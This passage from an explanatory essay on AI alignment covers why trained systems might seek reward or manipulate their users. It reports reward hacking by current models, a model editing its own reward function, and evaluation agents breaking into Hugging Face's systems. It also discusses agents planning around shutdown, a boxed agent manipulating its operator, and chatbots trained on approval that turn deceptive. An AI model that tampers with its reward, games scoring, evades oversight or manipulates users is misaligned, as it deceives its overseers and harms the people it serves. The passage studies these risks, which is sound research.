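Soares is right that good behaviour in training can't separate the theories, but he overstates this. People use language models in many different situations that no trainer foresaw, and a system with very strange drives should go wrong in a fair number of them. If it mostly doesn't, that is some evidence about its drives, though only at its present level of ability. The Oreo comparison has limits too. Few people live on Oreos, because a sweet tooth competes with other drives, including a wish to stay healthy. Natural selection also works on genes across generations, whereas gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts the model's parameters step by step. Soares grants this difference but replies that both methods work by small improvements, and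 that natural selection is known to have produced creatures that ignore what they were selected for.

### Agents that search for plans

The case for expecting a system to seek reward depends on how the system chooses its actions. Steven Byrnes, who researches this problem full-time, makes this case in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and restated it in 2026. He is responding to a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who expect the most capable future agents to learn mostly from their own experience and much less from human text. These agents would choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, where search means looking through possible plans for one expected to earn a high reward.

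Byrnes argues from what the algorithm does, which is to take a reward function, either code or a trained model, and find actions that score well on it. No step uses what the programmer intended the function to reward. A search good enough to find useful plans that nobody has thought of will also find unwelcome ones. In one well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* earned its points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of finishing the course.

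Researchers have coped with this problem for decades because they can watch the boat go round, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and thinks it will keep working for some time. The loop fails once an agent plans well enough to foresee that the programmers may switch it off or change it. The agent would then plan around them as it would any other obstacle, perhaps by behaving well until nobody could stop it.

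Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user shape the reward. If she asks the agent to improve her fitness, a neural network could turn the request into a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and her feedback on how satisfied she is could gradually correct the network. Byrnes replies that the agent could get more reward by forcing her to exercise without end, or by attaching her step counter to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton could fairly answer that she would report being dissatisfied. Her feedback would then correct the network, as long as she is free to give it and the agent can't influence what she reports.

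Byrnes doesn't claim that these agents would maximise their reward function exactly. The reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so the agent plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is. In unfamiliar situations, this estimate can differ from the reward. People who refuse an addictive drug are acting on such an estimate, and some recovering alcoholics in effect change their own reward by taking a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Although Byrnes and Turner disagree, both expect agents that sometimes turn down reward they could have. But Byrnes isn't much reassured by this, because an agent may depart from its reward function in many ways and still have no concern for the people around it, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that produces such concern.

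Byrnes exempts today's language models from most of this. They get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text. If people use a certain word in a certain context, the model learns to use it there too, without needing a motive to imitate them. It also picks up human habits, including ordinary decency. Byrnes therefore thinks that the kindness of current models is, with some caveats, real evidence about them. He adds that the share of reinforcement learning in their training is small but growing, and that callous behaviour seems to be growing with it.

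One reply to the argument is that developers could use a capable AI judge to watch everything the agent does, perhaps even its internal workings, and penalise cheating during training. Detecting a cheat looks easier than getting away with one, so a judge at least as capable as the agent should keep its advantage. But an agent could exploit flaws in a learned judge. In 2022, researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into blunders, without playing Go well. KataGo stayed the same throughout the attack, and a judge that developers keep retraining would be harder to beat. But the judge would also have to assess plans built on ideas that no human had written about, which is where a model trained on human text is weakest.

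Critics also point out that most people are not ruthless, even though, on Byrnes's own view, human brains run on reinforcement learning and search. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he believes more than 95% of people have, and which we don't understand well enough to copy. Upbringing surely matters too, and designers can choose an agent's early environment. But some people grow up in loving homes and remain callous, so a good environment doesn't seem to be enough.

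A more hopeful reply is that agents with this flaw will cheat at small things before they can do anything terrible, so developers will have warnings and time to respond. Developers have already had such warnings, but whether the warnings help depends on what developers fix, because an agent that has learned to avoid one cheat may have become more honest or just more careful about how it cheats.

### Whether a clever system would know what was meant

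Many people think this whole line of worry fails because an assistant clever enough to outwit its owner should also realise that she never wanted twenty cookies. Loosemore (2014) develops this objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He criticises stories in which someone tells a machine to maximise human happiness and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He finds them incoherent because the machine is supposed to be intelligent enough that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this.

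Loosemore thinks the stories seem plausible only because their tellers imagine one kind of machine. It stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and calculates a number for how good each outcome would be. Above all, it never doubts its conclusions, a trait he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a truly intelligent machine could not hold to this doctrine, because it would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its reasoning short for lack of time. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, it ought to take them seriously, but the story works only if it replies that it doesn't care.

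Loosemore's alternative, which he calls swarm relaxation, is a system in which a huge number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints reasonably well. Neural networks and brains work roughly like this. Its goals would be spread throughout the system and sensitive to context, so no single badly written line could ruin everything. Loosemore counted about seven billion swarm relaxation systems with human-level intelligence, all of them people, and no logical machines. He also predicted that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself along safer lines.

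The usual reply is that you can know what someone intends without being motivated by it. Hunters, for instance, think hard about what an animal wants in order to kill it. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. You learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue there get it, but this doesn't make you join the queue unless you already like ice cream or like doing what Ahmed does.

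For a maximiser, this reply succeeds. The cookie assistant can admit everything on Loosemore's list. Its camera may be faulty, the boundary between a cookie and a small cake is unclear, and its designers are telling it, truthfully, that they never meant it to serve twenty. But it concluded only that coaxing the owner would raise the count, which is correct. Doubts about its own reasoning give it grounds to check the count more carefully, but not to pursue something else. It also wouldn't rebuild itself as Loosemore predicts, because it would judge that plan by the count too, and an assistant that respected its designers' intentions would serve two cookies and score 2.

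The designers might try to write their intentions into the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore criticises, suggests that part of the program could check with the programmers whether a plan is what they meant, but worries that the machine might rewire their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check its plans before acting would do the rewiring without checking that first. He is right if the machine must check before every action, but if the programmers' approval is only one more thing that adds to its score, rewiring them may well raise the score. Much therefore depends on how the designers build the check, and they have to build it before the machine is clever enough to help them.

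Loosemore's argument has held up better as a description of language models, and the literal-minded genie was a poor forecast of how they would treat instructions. These models have no explicit goal statement, and many weak influences shape each answer, much as he recommended. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan as many cookies as possible for a children's party gets a shopping list and perhaps a remark about allergies, without having to specify that the plan should be safe for the guests. In a model trained on human text, understanding a request and responding to it sensibly come largely from the same source.

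Even so, his seven billion examples are a problem for his argument. Human beings are swarm relaxation systems, and many of us know why sweet things taste good and eat the Oreos anyway. Natural selection has no intentions for us to disobey, but knowing where the craving comes from doesn't remove it. Soares reports something comparable in chatbots that have encouraged users with symptoms of psychosis. When asked what to do about such a person, the chatbots all answer that he should get some sleep and that no one should tell him he is the chosen one. In long conversations, some have done the opposite. This is consistent with a system that has learned both the right answer and a habit of pleasing the person it is talking to, and that sometimes follows the habit instead.

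### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now see reward hacking in their most capable models often enough that it distorts their measurements. In June 2025, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, published results for OpenAI's o3 model on automatically scored tasks. METR looked for runs in which the model raised its score by exploiting the scoring or the task's set-up, without doing the task as intended. It found them in fewer than 1% of runs on a broad collection of mostly software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. The model could read the program that computed its score in the research tasks, which probably explains part of the difference. METR also noted that the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they evidently understood what users wanted.

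The problem remained a year later. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate about 24 times as long, with no change in the model's behaviour.

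This is not a rate of cheating. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and it has few tasks long enough to determine the upper end of the curve. A moderate number of disputed runs on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot, and METR does not regard its June figures as robust. Still, a developer who looked only at the scores would have been very wrong about what the model could do.

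None of this shows that the models pursue reward. Turner complains that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model may find an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer, for example by writing the expected results into a program that should compute them. Or it may try to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by altering the program that assigns it. Nearly all the reported cases are of the first kind, which a system made of habits could easily produce. If writing in the expected results earned high scores during training, training will have made it more common.

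In practice, Turner's two categories can be hard to tell apart. A commenter on his essay proposes asking where in the chain of causes leading to a reward the system intervenes. In the kitchen, the chain runs from the baking to the eating, then to the camera, the number in the computer and finally the change that training makes to the assistant. Breaking each cookie in two interferes near the beginning, and changing the stored number interferes near the end. An assistant that holds a cookie up to the camera and takes it away again interferes somewhere in the middle, and it is hard to say which category it belongs to.

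Models have so far rarely interfered with their own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment from 2024, Anthropic trained its Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the opportunity to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He would have predicted this result, but it counts for less against Cohen and colleagues, whose argument concerns agents much better at planning than that model. They could also point out that the model sometimes modified its reward function without ever having been trained to do so.

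Reading a model's reasoning also doesn't settle whether it pursues reward. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this sometimes includes the word "reward". A sentence such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may mean that the model is pursuing reward. But "reward" may be a loose word for doing well, or the model may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. The model may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else.

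An incident in July 2026 comes closer to showing that a system can pursue the score itself. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. As far as METR could tell, they did so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. A model that only repeats tricks from its training would be unlikely to do this. Still, the incident doesn't show that the agents cared only about the score, since a student who cares about more than marks would also like to see the marking scheme before an exam.

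Turner has suggested a stricter test, in which researchers would let a system choose between getting a higher reward without doing the task and finishing the task for no extra reward. He would count the system as a reward-seeker if it chose the reward more than 70% of the time across a wide range of tasks, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had come to behave this way through ordinary training, without anyone telling it to maximise reward. The cookie assistant would face the same choice if its camera broke while the owner was waiting for her two cookies.

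## Why changing the user can pay better than serving the user

An assistant that changes what its owner wants doesn't need to tamper with its camera. It can serve her new wants faithfully while the camera counts every cookie correctly. This could happen even with a system that aims to satisfy wants rather than to get reward for its own sake, as long as it picks the plan that satisfies the most wants.

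### Wants inside the formula

Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, considers an AI that chooses whatever policy maximises the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. This probability depends on both how well the AI works and what the instructions are. If the designers write a particular instruction into the formula being maximised as a constant, the AI can raise the probability only by working better. But if the formula contains a variable for whatever the user asks, Yudkowsky tells designers, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user", because the AI can also raise the probability by getting her to ask for something easier.

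In the kitchen, this is the difference between "bring her the two cookies she asked for at breakfast" and "make sure she gets the cookies she asks for". An assistant can also satisfy the second instruction by making sure she never asks for cookies. Most people would use either sentence without noticing this difference.

Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* extends this reasoning beyond instructions to any goal whose pursuit involves an AI's users or programmers. For example, an AI that aims to improve its own abilities will do better if its programmers don't interfere, so it has a reason to influence them. He says this holds unless the designers do something to prevent it.

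However, an incentive to change what users want doesn't mean the assistant will act on it. Much ordinary influence involves the same incentive. A baker, for example, may let the smell of bread drift into the street to make passers-by want some. Whether the assistant uses mild influence like this, something as strong as hypnosis, or neither depends on how much effort each takes and how well it works.

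### What hypnosis costs and earns

Suppose that baking each cookie takes the assistant effort worth 0.1 points of its score, and hypnotising the owner takes effort worth 3 points. These numbers are invented, but baking and persuasion would both take some time and effort. The owner wants two cookies a day.

Suppose a user wants two cookies a day and the assistant's score counts wants satisfied. Serving her two cookies earns 2 points and loses 0.2, for a net of 1.8 a day. If the assistant first hypnotises her into wanting twenty, it earns 20 points, loses 2 for the cookies and 3 for the hypnosis, and nets 15.

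If hypnosis fails, the assistant still has only two wants to satisfy, and the attempt subtracts 3, so its net reward is −1.2. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected reward from trying is 15*p* − 1.2(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 1.8 it would get without hypnosis when *p* is above about 18.5%, so a maximiser would try even if it expected to fail four times out of five.

That calculation covers a single day. If the new appetite lasts, the assistant gains 16.2 on every day that follows but has to hypnotize the user only once, so the chance of success it needs is divided by the number of days. It is about 1.9% over ten days and 0.05% over a year. The user doesn't have to want as many as twenty cookies, either. If hypnosis is certain to work, making the user want six is enough to offset the hypnosis on the first day.

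The result is different if the score is the share of wants satisfied. The designers must then decide how to score a day without any wants, and they might reasonably give it full marks, since the owner has nothing to complain about. Serving two cookies earns 1 a day minus a deduction of 0.2, for a net of 0.8. Abolishing the want brings a single deduction of 3, after which the assistant earns 1 a day for doing nothing.

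| Plan | Wants satisfied | Share of wants satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Serve two cookies | 1.8 a day | 0.8 a day |
| Raise the want to twenty | 15 on the first day, then 18 a day | −4 on the first day, then −1 a day |
| Abolish the want | −3 on the first day, then 0 a day | −2 on the first day, then 1 a day |

If the assistant's score is the share, serving her and removing the want each give a net total of 12 after 15 days. After that, removing the want gains 0.2 more per day than serving her. An assistant would therefore remove the want if it planned a month ahead, but not if it planned only a week ahead.

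Many reinforcement learners also discount the future, counting each day's reward for a little less than the previous day's. If the discount is 10% a day, the stream of 0.2s is worth 2, which is too little to make hypnosis worthwhile. At 5%, the stream is worth 4, which is enough. The discount makes no difference to an assistant that counts wants, because its gain on the first day is large enough by itself.

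The designers could give a day without wants no marks instead of full marks. The assistant would then reduce her appetite to a single cookie, and the only improvement would be that she still gets that cookie. The assistant would net 0.9 a day and break even after 30 days instead of 15.

All of the gain from abolishing the want comes from avoiding the 0.1 deducted for each cookie. If nothing were deducted, serving her would net 1 a day and hypnosis would gain nothing. Saving effort is a very ordinary objective. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) studies it in simulations of people who steer a robot arm with the robot's help, for instance to put an object on one of several trays. The robot's objective is only to get the task done with as little assistance as possible, yet such a robot can shift which tray a person aims for.

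These two similar scores push the owner's appetite in opposite directions because of a general pattern that *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes. A system told to satisfy someone's preferences in effect has a separate goal for each preference she might hold, and each goal counts only if she holds that preference. The system therefore does best if she holds whichever preference it can score highest on. Multiplying the scores for some preferences by a constant can change which preference that is. Scoring the share of wants satisfied rescales the count in this way, because it divides the count by the number of wants.

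As long as the owner wants two cookies, both scores rank her days in the same order, so testing can't distinguish them. To choose between the scores, the designers would have to decide how a good day for someone who wants twenty cookies compares with a good day for someone who wants two, and they can't learn that from her behaviour so far.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* also suggests calling a process of learning human values honest if the values people end up with don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. The cookie assistant fails this test badly, because its owner ends up wanting either twenty cookies or none, depending on whether the assistant's designers divided by *w*.

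The designers could penalise the assistant for hypnosis, but the penalty would have to exceed everything the assistant could gain from it. Over a year, that gain is about 73 if the assistant is scored on the share and about 5,900 if it is scored on the count, so a penalty of 100 would be enough in the first case and far too small in the second. The designers also have to recognise hypnosis when it happens. A rule against swinging watches would not stop the assistant from influencing her by remarking every afternoon on how tired she looks and how good the kitchen smells.

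### An operator in a closed room

Since a longer horizon makes hypnosis more attractive, designers might try to shorten it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed a design that confines an advanced agent to a sealed room with a human operator, who asks it questions and rewards its answers. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, and the agent is designed to maximize only the reward it receives within the episode. Nothing it could achieve in the outside world would increase that reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there.

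The operator, however, is inside the room. When Cohen put the design up for public discussion, he asked a critic how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the agent's best route to reward. The critic put the probability above 90% if an episode allowed enough exchanges and each answer could be long enough.

That figure is one person's untested guess. But the critic had in mind something closer to conversation than to a trance. The agent might talk the operator into a view of the world in which it deserves generous rewards, or give answers that feel so insightful that the operator keeps asking for more. In the cookie example, a long conversation makes hypnosis easier and more likely to work.

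The participants also discussed a smaller and more believable case. Suppose the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, giving it would send the operator out of the room and end the episode, so the agent could expect more reward for saying no. This doesn't require changing what the operator wants in general. The critic suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any point, which would remove the agent's reason to prolong the conversation. Cohen agreed that this was possible.

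Cohen accepted that his design gave no guarantee about what would happen to the operator, but he argued that the damage would probably stay small. An operator who left the room devoted to the agent would be one person with an unusual motive, and most such people can't do much harm. The agent would have no reason to give the operator dangerous skills, and surprising outcomes are much less likely when nothing is optimising for them. The critic thought Cohen underestimated the harm that ideas can do. An extremely persuasive but mistaken idea could spread from the operator to many other people, even though the agent had only been seeking a high reward.

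Cohen also suggested having a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with no power except to end the episode. If this failed, he said, the designers could change the set-up and try again. The critic objected that blocking each trick and rerunning the agent would give it many chances to find one that does lasting harm, whereas abandoning the design the first time an operator was taken in would limit the designers to one accident. Cohen wasn't convinced, since nothing would push the agent towards the harmful tricks in particular, and the two did not settle the matter.

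In the kitchen example, limiting the assistant to one-day episodes would protect the owner if its score were the share of her wants satisfied, because abolishing a want takes 15 days to produce a net gain in score. The limit would not protect her if the score were the number of wants satisfied, because raising her appetite to twenty produces a net gain by the end of the day.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

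Designers of real systems don't know how much effort changing a user would take, but they can check whether an incentive to do so is possible by drawing what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this. In these diagrams, an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. A square marks the agent's decision, a diamond its utility (the score it maximises), and circles everything else. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides. No arrow leaves the utility, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

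Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to suit the posts to her interests so that she clicks on them, but they don't want it to show her polarising posts that make her clicks more predictable. The system has a model of her original opinions, which it consults when it chooses posts. The posts can lead to clicks in two ways:

- posts shown → clicks
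- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

A system has a control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable can raise the system's score. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through that variable. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, so the system may have an incentive to control them. For instance, it might show her posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

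The system has no control incentive over her original opinions, because no arrow runs from the posts to the opinions she held before she saw them. This is true even though those opinions affect the clicks and the system would gain if it could rewrite them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, because her decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. She has none over illness among the students, which also affects the results, because her decision has no effect on it.

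The cookie assistant decides whether to hypnotise the owner and how many cookies to bake. Hypnosis affects what she wants, and what she wants affects the score, so the assistant can influence the score by hypnotising her.

The formal definition behind the theorem is based on how much of the score depends on that path. The assistant has a control incentive over a variable if the expected score of its best plan would change if that variable alone took the value it would have had under some other decision. When the score counts wants satisfied, the best plan for one day is to hypnotise the owner and bake twenty cookies, which nets 15. If her want alone had stayed at two, as it would have without hypnosis, the assistant would still lose 3 points for the hypnosis and 2 for the cookies but satisfy only two wants, so it would net −3. The assistant therefore has a control incentive over her want,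 because the plan scores well only by changing it.

These diagrams don't include quantities. The two scores have the same diagram, although one leads the assistant to raise her appetite and the other to remove it, and the diagram doesn't show that removing it takes 15 days to become worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that designers must already know what affects what. They add that this is often easier than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system. The designers didn't build the user, though, so the arrows that run through her are probably the most likely to be missing.

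*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) diagrams recommendation over several steps, where a recommendation can earn clicks later by changing the user's opinions now. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users early so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably.

A diagram also describes an ideal agent that finds the best plan. If a real system's users change, the designers will want to know whether the system was steering them or the change was a side effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on its definition of an agent, roughly a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the owner's appetite has grown since the assistant arrived. The designers could change the score so that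 her appetite no longer affects it, and make sure the assistant can learn of the change. If the assistant then stops doing whatever makes her hungrier, the influence was part of how it earned its score. If it carries on, her growing appetite was probably a side effect.

A finished system may fail to adapt because its training is over. Kenton and colleagues compare this to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold weather, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The researchers therefore apply the test to a system together with the process that created it.

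This matters for the disagreement over whether trained systems pursue reward. An assistant made of habits, as Turner describes, might praise its own baking every afternoon without aiming to make its owner hungrier. But if training strengthened that habit because it made her hungrier and so raised the count, the training process was steering her appetite, even though the finished assistant has no plan to do so.

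### Scoring against the original want

The recommender has a control incentive over the user's opinions only if its posts affect her opinions and her opinions affect its score. Carey and colleagues point out that designers can't do much about the effect of posts on opinions, but they can change the score. They could reward the system for the clicks that a model of her original opinions predicts, rather than for her actual clicks. The system would still be rewarded for choosing posts she likes, but changing her opinions would no longer raise its score, because the model's predictions would still be based on her original opinions.

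In the kitchen example, the designers would fix *w* at its original value of two. If the assistant hypnotises the owner into wanting twenty cookies and bakes them all, it satisfies two original wants but incurs a penalty of 5, for a total of −3. If it hypnotises her into wanting none and bakes nothing, it satisfies neither original want and still incurs the penalty for hypnosis. Serving two cookies is now the best plan under either score.

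The repair works only if the prediction is about the original person. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone, so that earlier posts don't affect the prediction. But a company would be tempted to keep its model up to date instead. If the designers re-estimate the owner's appetite every 30 days, an assistant that plans further ahead can hypnotise her on the 29th day and collect 18 a day once the new estimate arrives.

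Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. Suppose the designers fix the want at two but also reward the assistant for keeping the owner company in the kitchen. A hungrier owner spends more time there, so the assistant has a reason to act much as it would if her appetite still counted. If the designers left out the arrow from appetite to time in the kitchen, the diagram would show no control incentive over her appetite.

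An assistant can still influence its owner's tastes after the incentive to do so is removed. Two fresh cookies a day may well give the owner a taste for cookies she would not otherwise have developed. This doesn't raise the assistant's score, but the score also gives it no reason to avoid the change.

The main drawback of the repair appears when the owner changes her mind for her own reasons. Suppose that after half a year she talks to her doctor and gives up cookies. The assistant's response depends on a detail of the score that designers could easily overlook. If it earns points for cookies that her original self would have enjoyed, it keeps baking two a day and she keeps throwing them away, which is wasteful and annoying but not much worse. But if it earns points for cookies she actually eats, up to two a day, it now earns nothing. The score was meant to protect her from hypnosis, but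 hypnotising her back to her old appetite would now lose the assistant 3 points and then earn it a net 1.8 a day, putting it ahead on the second day.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls this problem reward lock-in and illustrates it with a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game. A person and a robot work together for a high score, but the person also prefers some kitchen jobs to others. The robot can block access to the onions or the plates. The person will then usually do the job that is still available for the sake of the score, and evidently comes to like it more.

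If the robot maximises the person's current reward at each moment, and the person starts out preferring to deliver soups, the robot has an incentive to shift that preference to onions. Players can deliver three onions for every plate of soup, so a person who enjoys delivering onions has more chances for enjoyment. This is the same incentive as raising the owner's appetite to twenty. If the robot instead maximises the reward the person started with, it has an incentive to keep them from ever delivering an onion, in case their preference shifts. It stands in their way even when an onion would help.

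The same paper also shows that when a system is scored by a person's original preferences, the highest-scoring action can be to change the person, as with the owner who gave up cookies. In one small example, the influence that is best by the original preferences leaves the person in a state that scores 0 under those preferences but −5 under the new ones. The person ends up miserable even though the result is the best one by the designers' standard.

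Designers want the assistant to follow the owner's own changes of mind and ignore the ones it caused. If she changes her mind on a doctor's advice, the change is easy to count as her own, but it is harder to classify if the assistant reminded her to see the doctor. Any rule for sorting the changes becomes part of the score, which gives the assistant a reason to cause changes that the rule will count as hers.

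### Treating the want as unknown

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines a definite objective. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he sets out three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. For example, a robot that watches someone's morning routine can learn how much she values coffee.

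Researchers make this precise with assistance games. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes these as games between a human who knows the payoff and a robot that must maximise the same payoff without knowing it. In the notation of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is the human's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

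Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that the owner wants two cookies and a 5% chance that she wants twenty. Its true score is the number of wants it satisfies, minus 0.1 for each cookie it bakes. Baking two scores 1.8 in either case. Baking twenty scores 0 if she wants two and 18 if she wants twenty, for an average of 0.9. If the assistant can ask her first, at a deduction of 0.1, and she answers truthfully, its expected score is 2.51. So it asks, although nobody told it to, because it doesn't know how many she wants.

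A robot that is uncertain about its owner's preferences has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If she reaches for the switch, she presumably knows something about her preferences that the robot doesn't, so being stopped is better by the robot's own standard. This safeguard depends on the owner trying to use the switch, which she may never do if she has been hypnotised.

Hypnosis looks like a bad plan in this game, because θ is a fact about the owner that the assistant cannot change. Suppose a woman who wants two cookies asks for twenty on 1% of days, perhaps for a party, while a woman who wants twenty asks for them on 90% of days. If the owner asks for twenty unprompted, the assistant should raise its probability that she wants twenty from 5% to about 83%. If it has hypnotised her, she is equally likely to ask for twenty whatever she really wants, so her request carries no information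 and the probability stays at 5%. Hypnosis therefore lowers the assistant's reward by 3 and removes its only way of learning what she wants.

All this depends on the assistant knowing that her request came from the hypnosis. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole way of acting, which determines how likely the action was under each possible goal. If the assistant is wrong about how she behaves, it draws the wrong conclusion from her actions.

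The mistake can do harm even without any intention to manipulate. Suppose the owner's appetite grows by a tenth each month because the assistant always gives her as many cookies as she wants. After two years she wants nearly twenty. An assistant that treats her preferences as fixed will conclude that it has discovered what she wanted all along. Each wrong inference leads it to bake more, and the extra cookies increase her appetite again.

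*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) identifies a similar mistake in the usual methods of learning preferences, which assume that people act more or less optimally on fixed preferences. The paper studies people who are still learning what they like. In each round, the person sees how rewarding an option was and tells the robot which one to choose next, and the robot tries to infer how good the options are. If she asks for ginger cookies because she has never tried them, a robot that assumes she already knows her tastes will infer that ginger is her favourite. A robot that allows for her learning has a better chance of understanding her, but modelling how she learns still leaves out how the robot itself changes her.

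Deliberate manipulation becomes worthwhile when the assistant can predict that hypnotising the user will change her answer and that its learning rule will still accept that answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses agents that maximise a reward while still learning it from a person, which makes the person's feedback something they can optimise. It calls a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a reward function that the agent prefers. It calls the process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, in which case learning is like ordinary updating on evidence.

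A riggable process can lead an agent to act in a way that makes no sense under any of the goals it is considering. Suppose the assistant accepts whatever the owner says at breakfast as her true want, and can hypnotise her beforehand. Hypnotising her before baking twenty cookies lowers the net score by 3 whichever number she really wants, from 0 to −3 if it is two and from 18 to 15 if it is twenty. An assistant that cared about her true want would therefore not hypnotise her. The assistant that takes her word hypnotises her into saying "twenty", because her answer decides which score applies, and 15 is more than the 1.8 it would get for an honest "two".

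The paper also offers a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the kitchen, the designers could score the assistant by what the owner would have said at breakfast if it had left her alone. This is better than fixing her want at two forever, because it still counts changes that would have happened without the assistant, such as her listening to her doctor. But somebody has to estimate what she would have said in a situation that never occurred. The method also excludes good influence, such as the assistant truthfully telling her how much sugar the cookies contain.

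Assistance games therefore don't solve the problem, and Russell doesn't claim that they do. His open questions include how to deal with the fact that human preferences can change, and in particular how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

One could try to keep θ fixed by having it specify what the owner wants in every circumstance. She might usually want two cookies, but none if her doctor advises against them and twenty if someone has hypnotised her. An assistant that learned all of this correctly would know that it could score highest by hypnotising her. It would refrain only if θ also included how much she minds being hypnotised, and if it learned that before it tried.

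## What experiments show about systems that influence their users

Suppose the household assistant's owner eats five cookies one evening instead of her usual two. She may have wanted five all along and held back until the assistant encouraged her. The assistant may have told her, falsely, that the new recipe contained no sugar, which changed her beliefs about the cookies but not her tastes. Or it may have given her an appetite for five that will still be there next month, even without the assistant.

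The camera counts five cookies each time, but only the new appetite is hypnosis. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because someone has to check again later. Most experiments have measured something easier, such as whether a system exploits wants people already have, or whether it changes a belief or a rating.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, each played by another language model. They published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It used four kinds of conversation:

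- In "therapy-talk", a user describes a temptation, such as gambling, theft or drugs, and would like some encouragement.
- In "booking-assistance", a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, an event ticket or a restaurant table. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this.
- In "action-advice", a user is undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping a medicine. The user then acts, and how that turns out affects the later ratings.
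- In "political-questions", a user asks about a contested topic in a way that gives away his own opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations, so none was repeated. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that had already had safety training. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, a method that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process with new conversations.

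The chatbot varies its answers at random and training keeps whatever pleased the user, so the procedure involves no planning. Williams and colleagues were therefore surprised by how quickly the chatbot became harmful. It was almost entirely harmless at first, apart from some of its advice on what actions to take and a tendency to agree with people about politics. Within a few rounds of training it behaved harmfully in all four settings, and it became more extreme as training went on.

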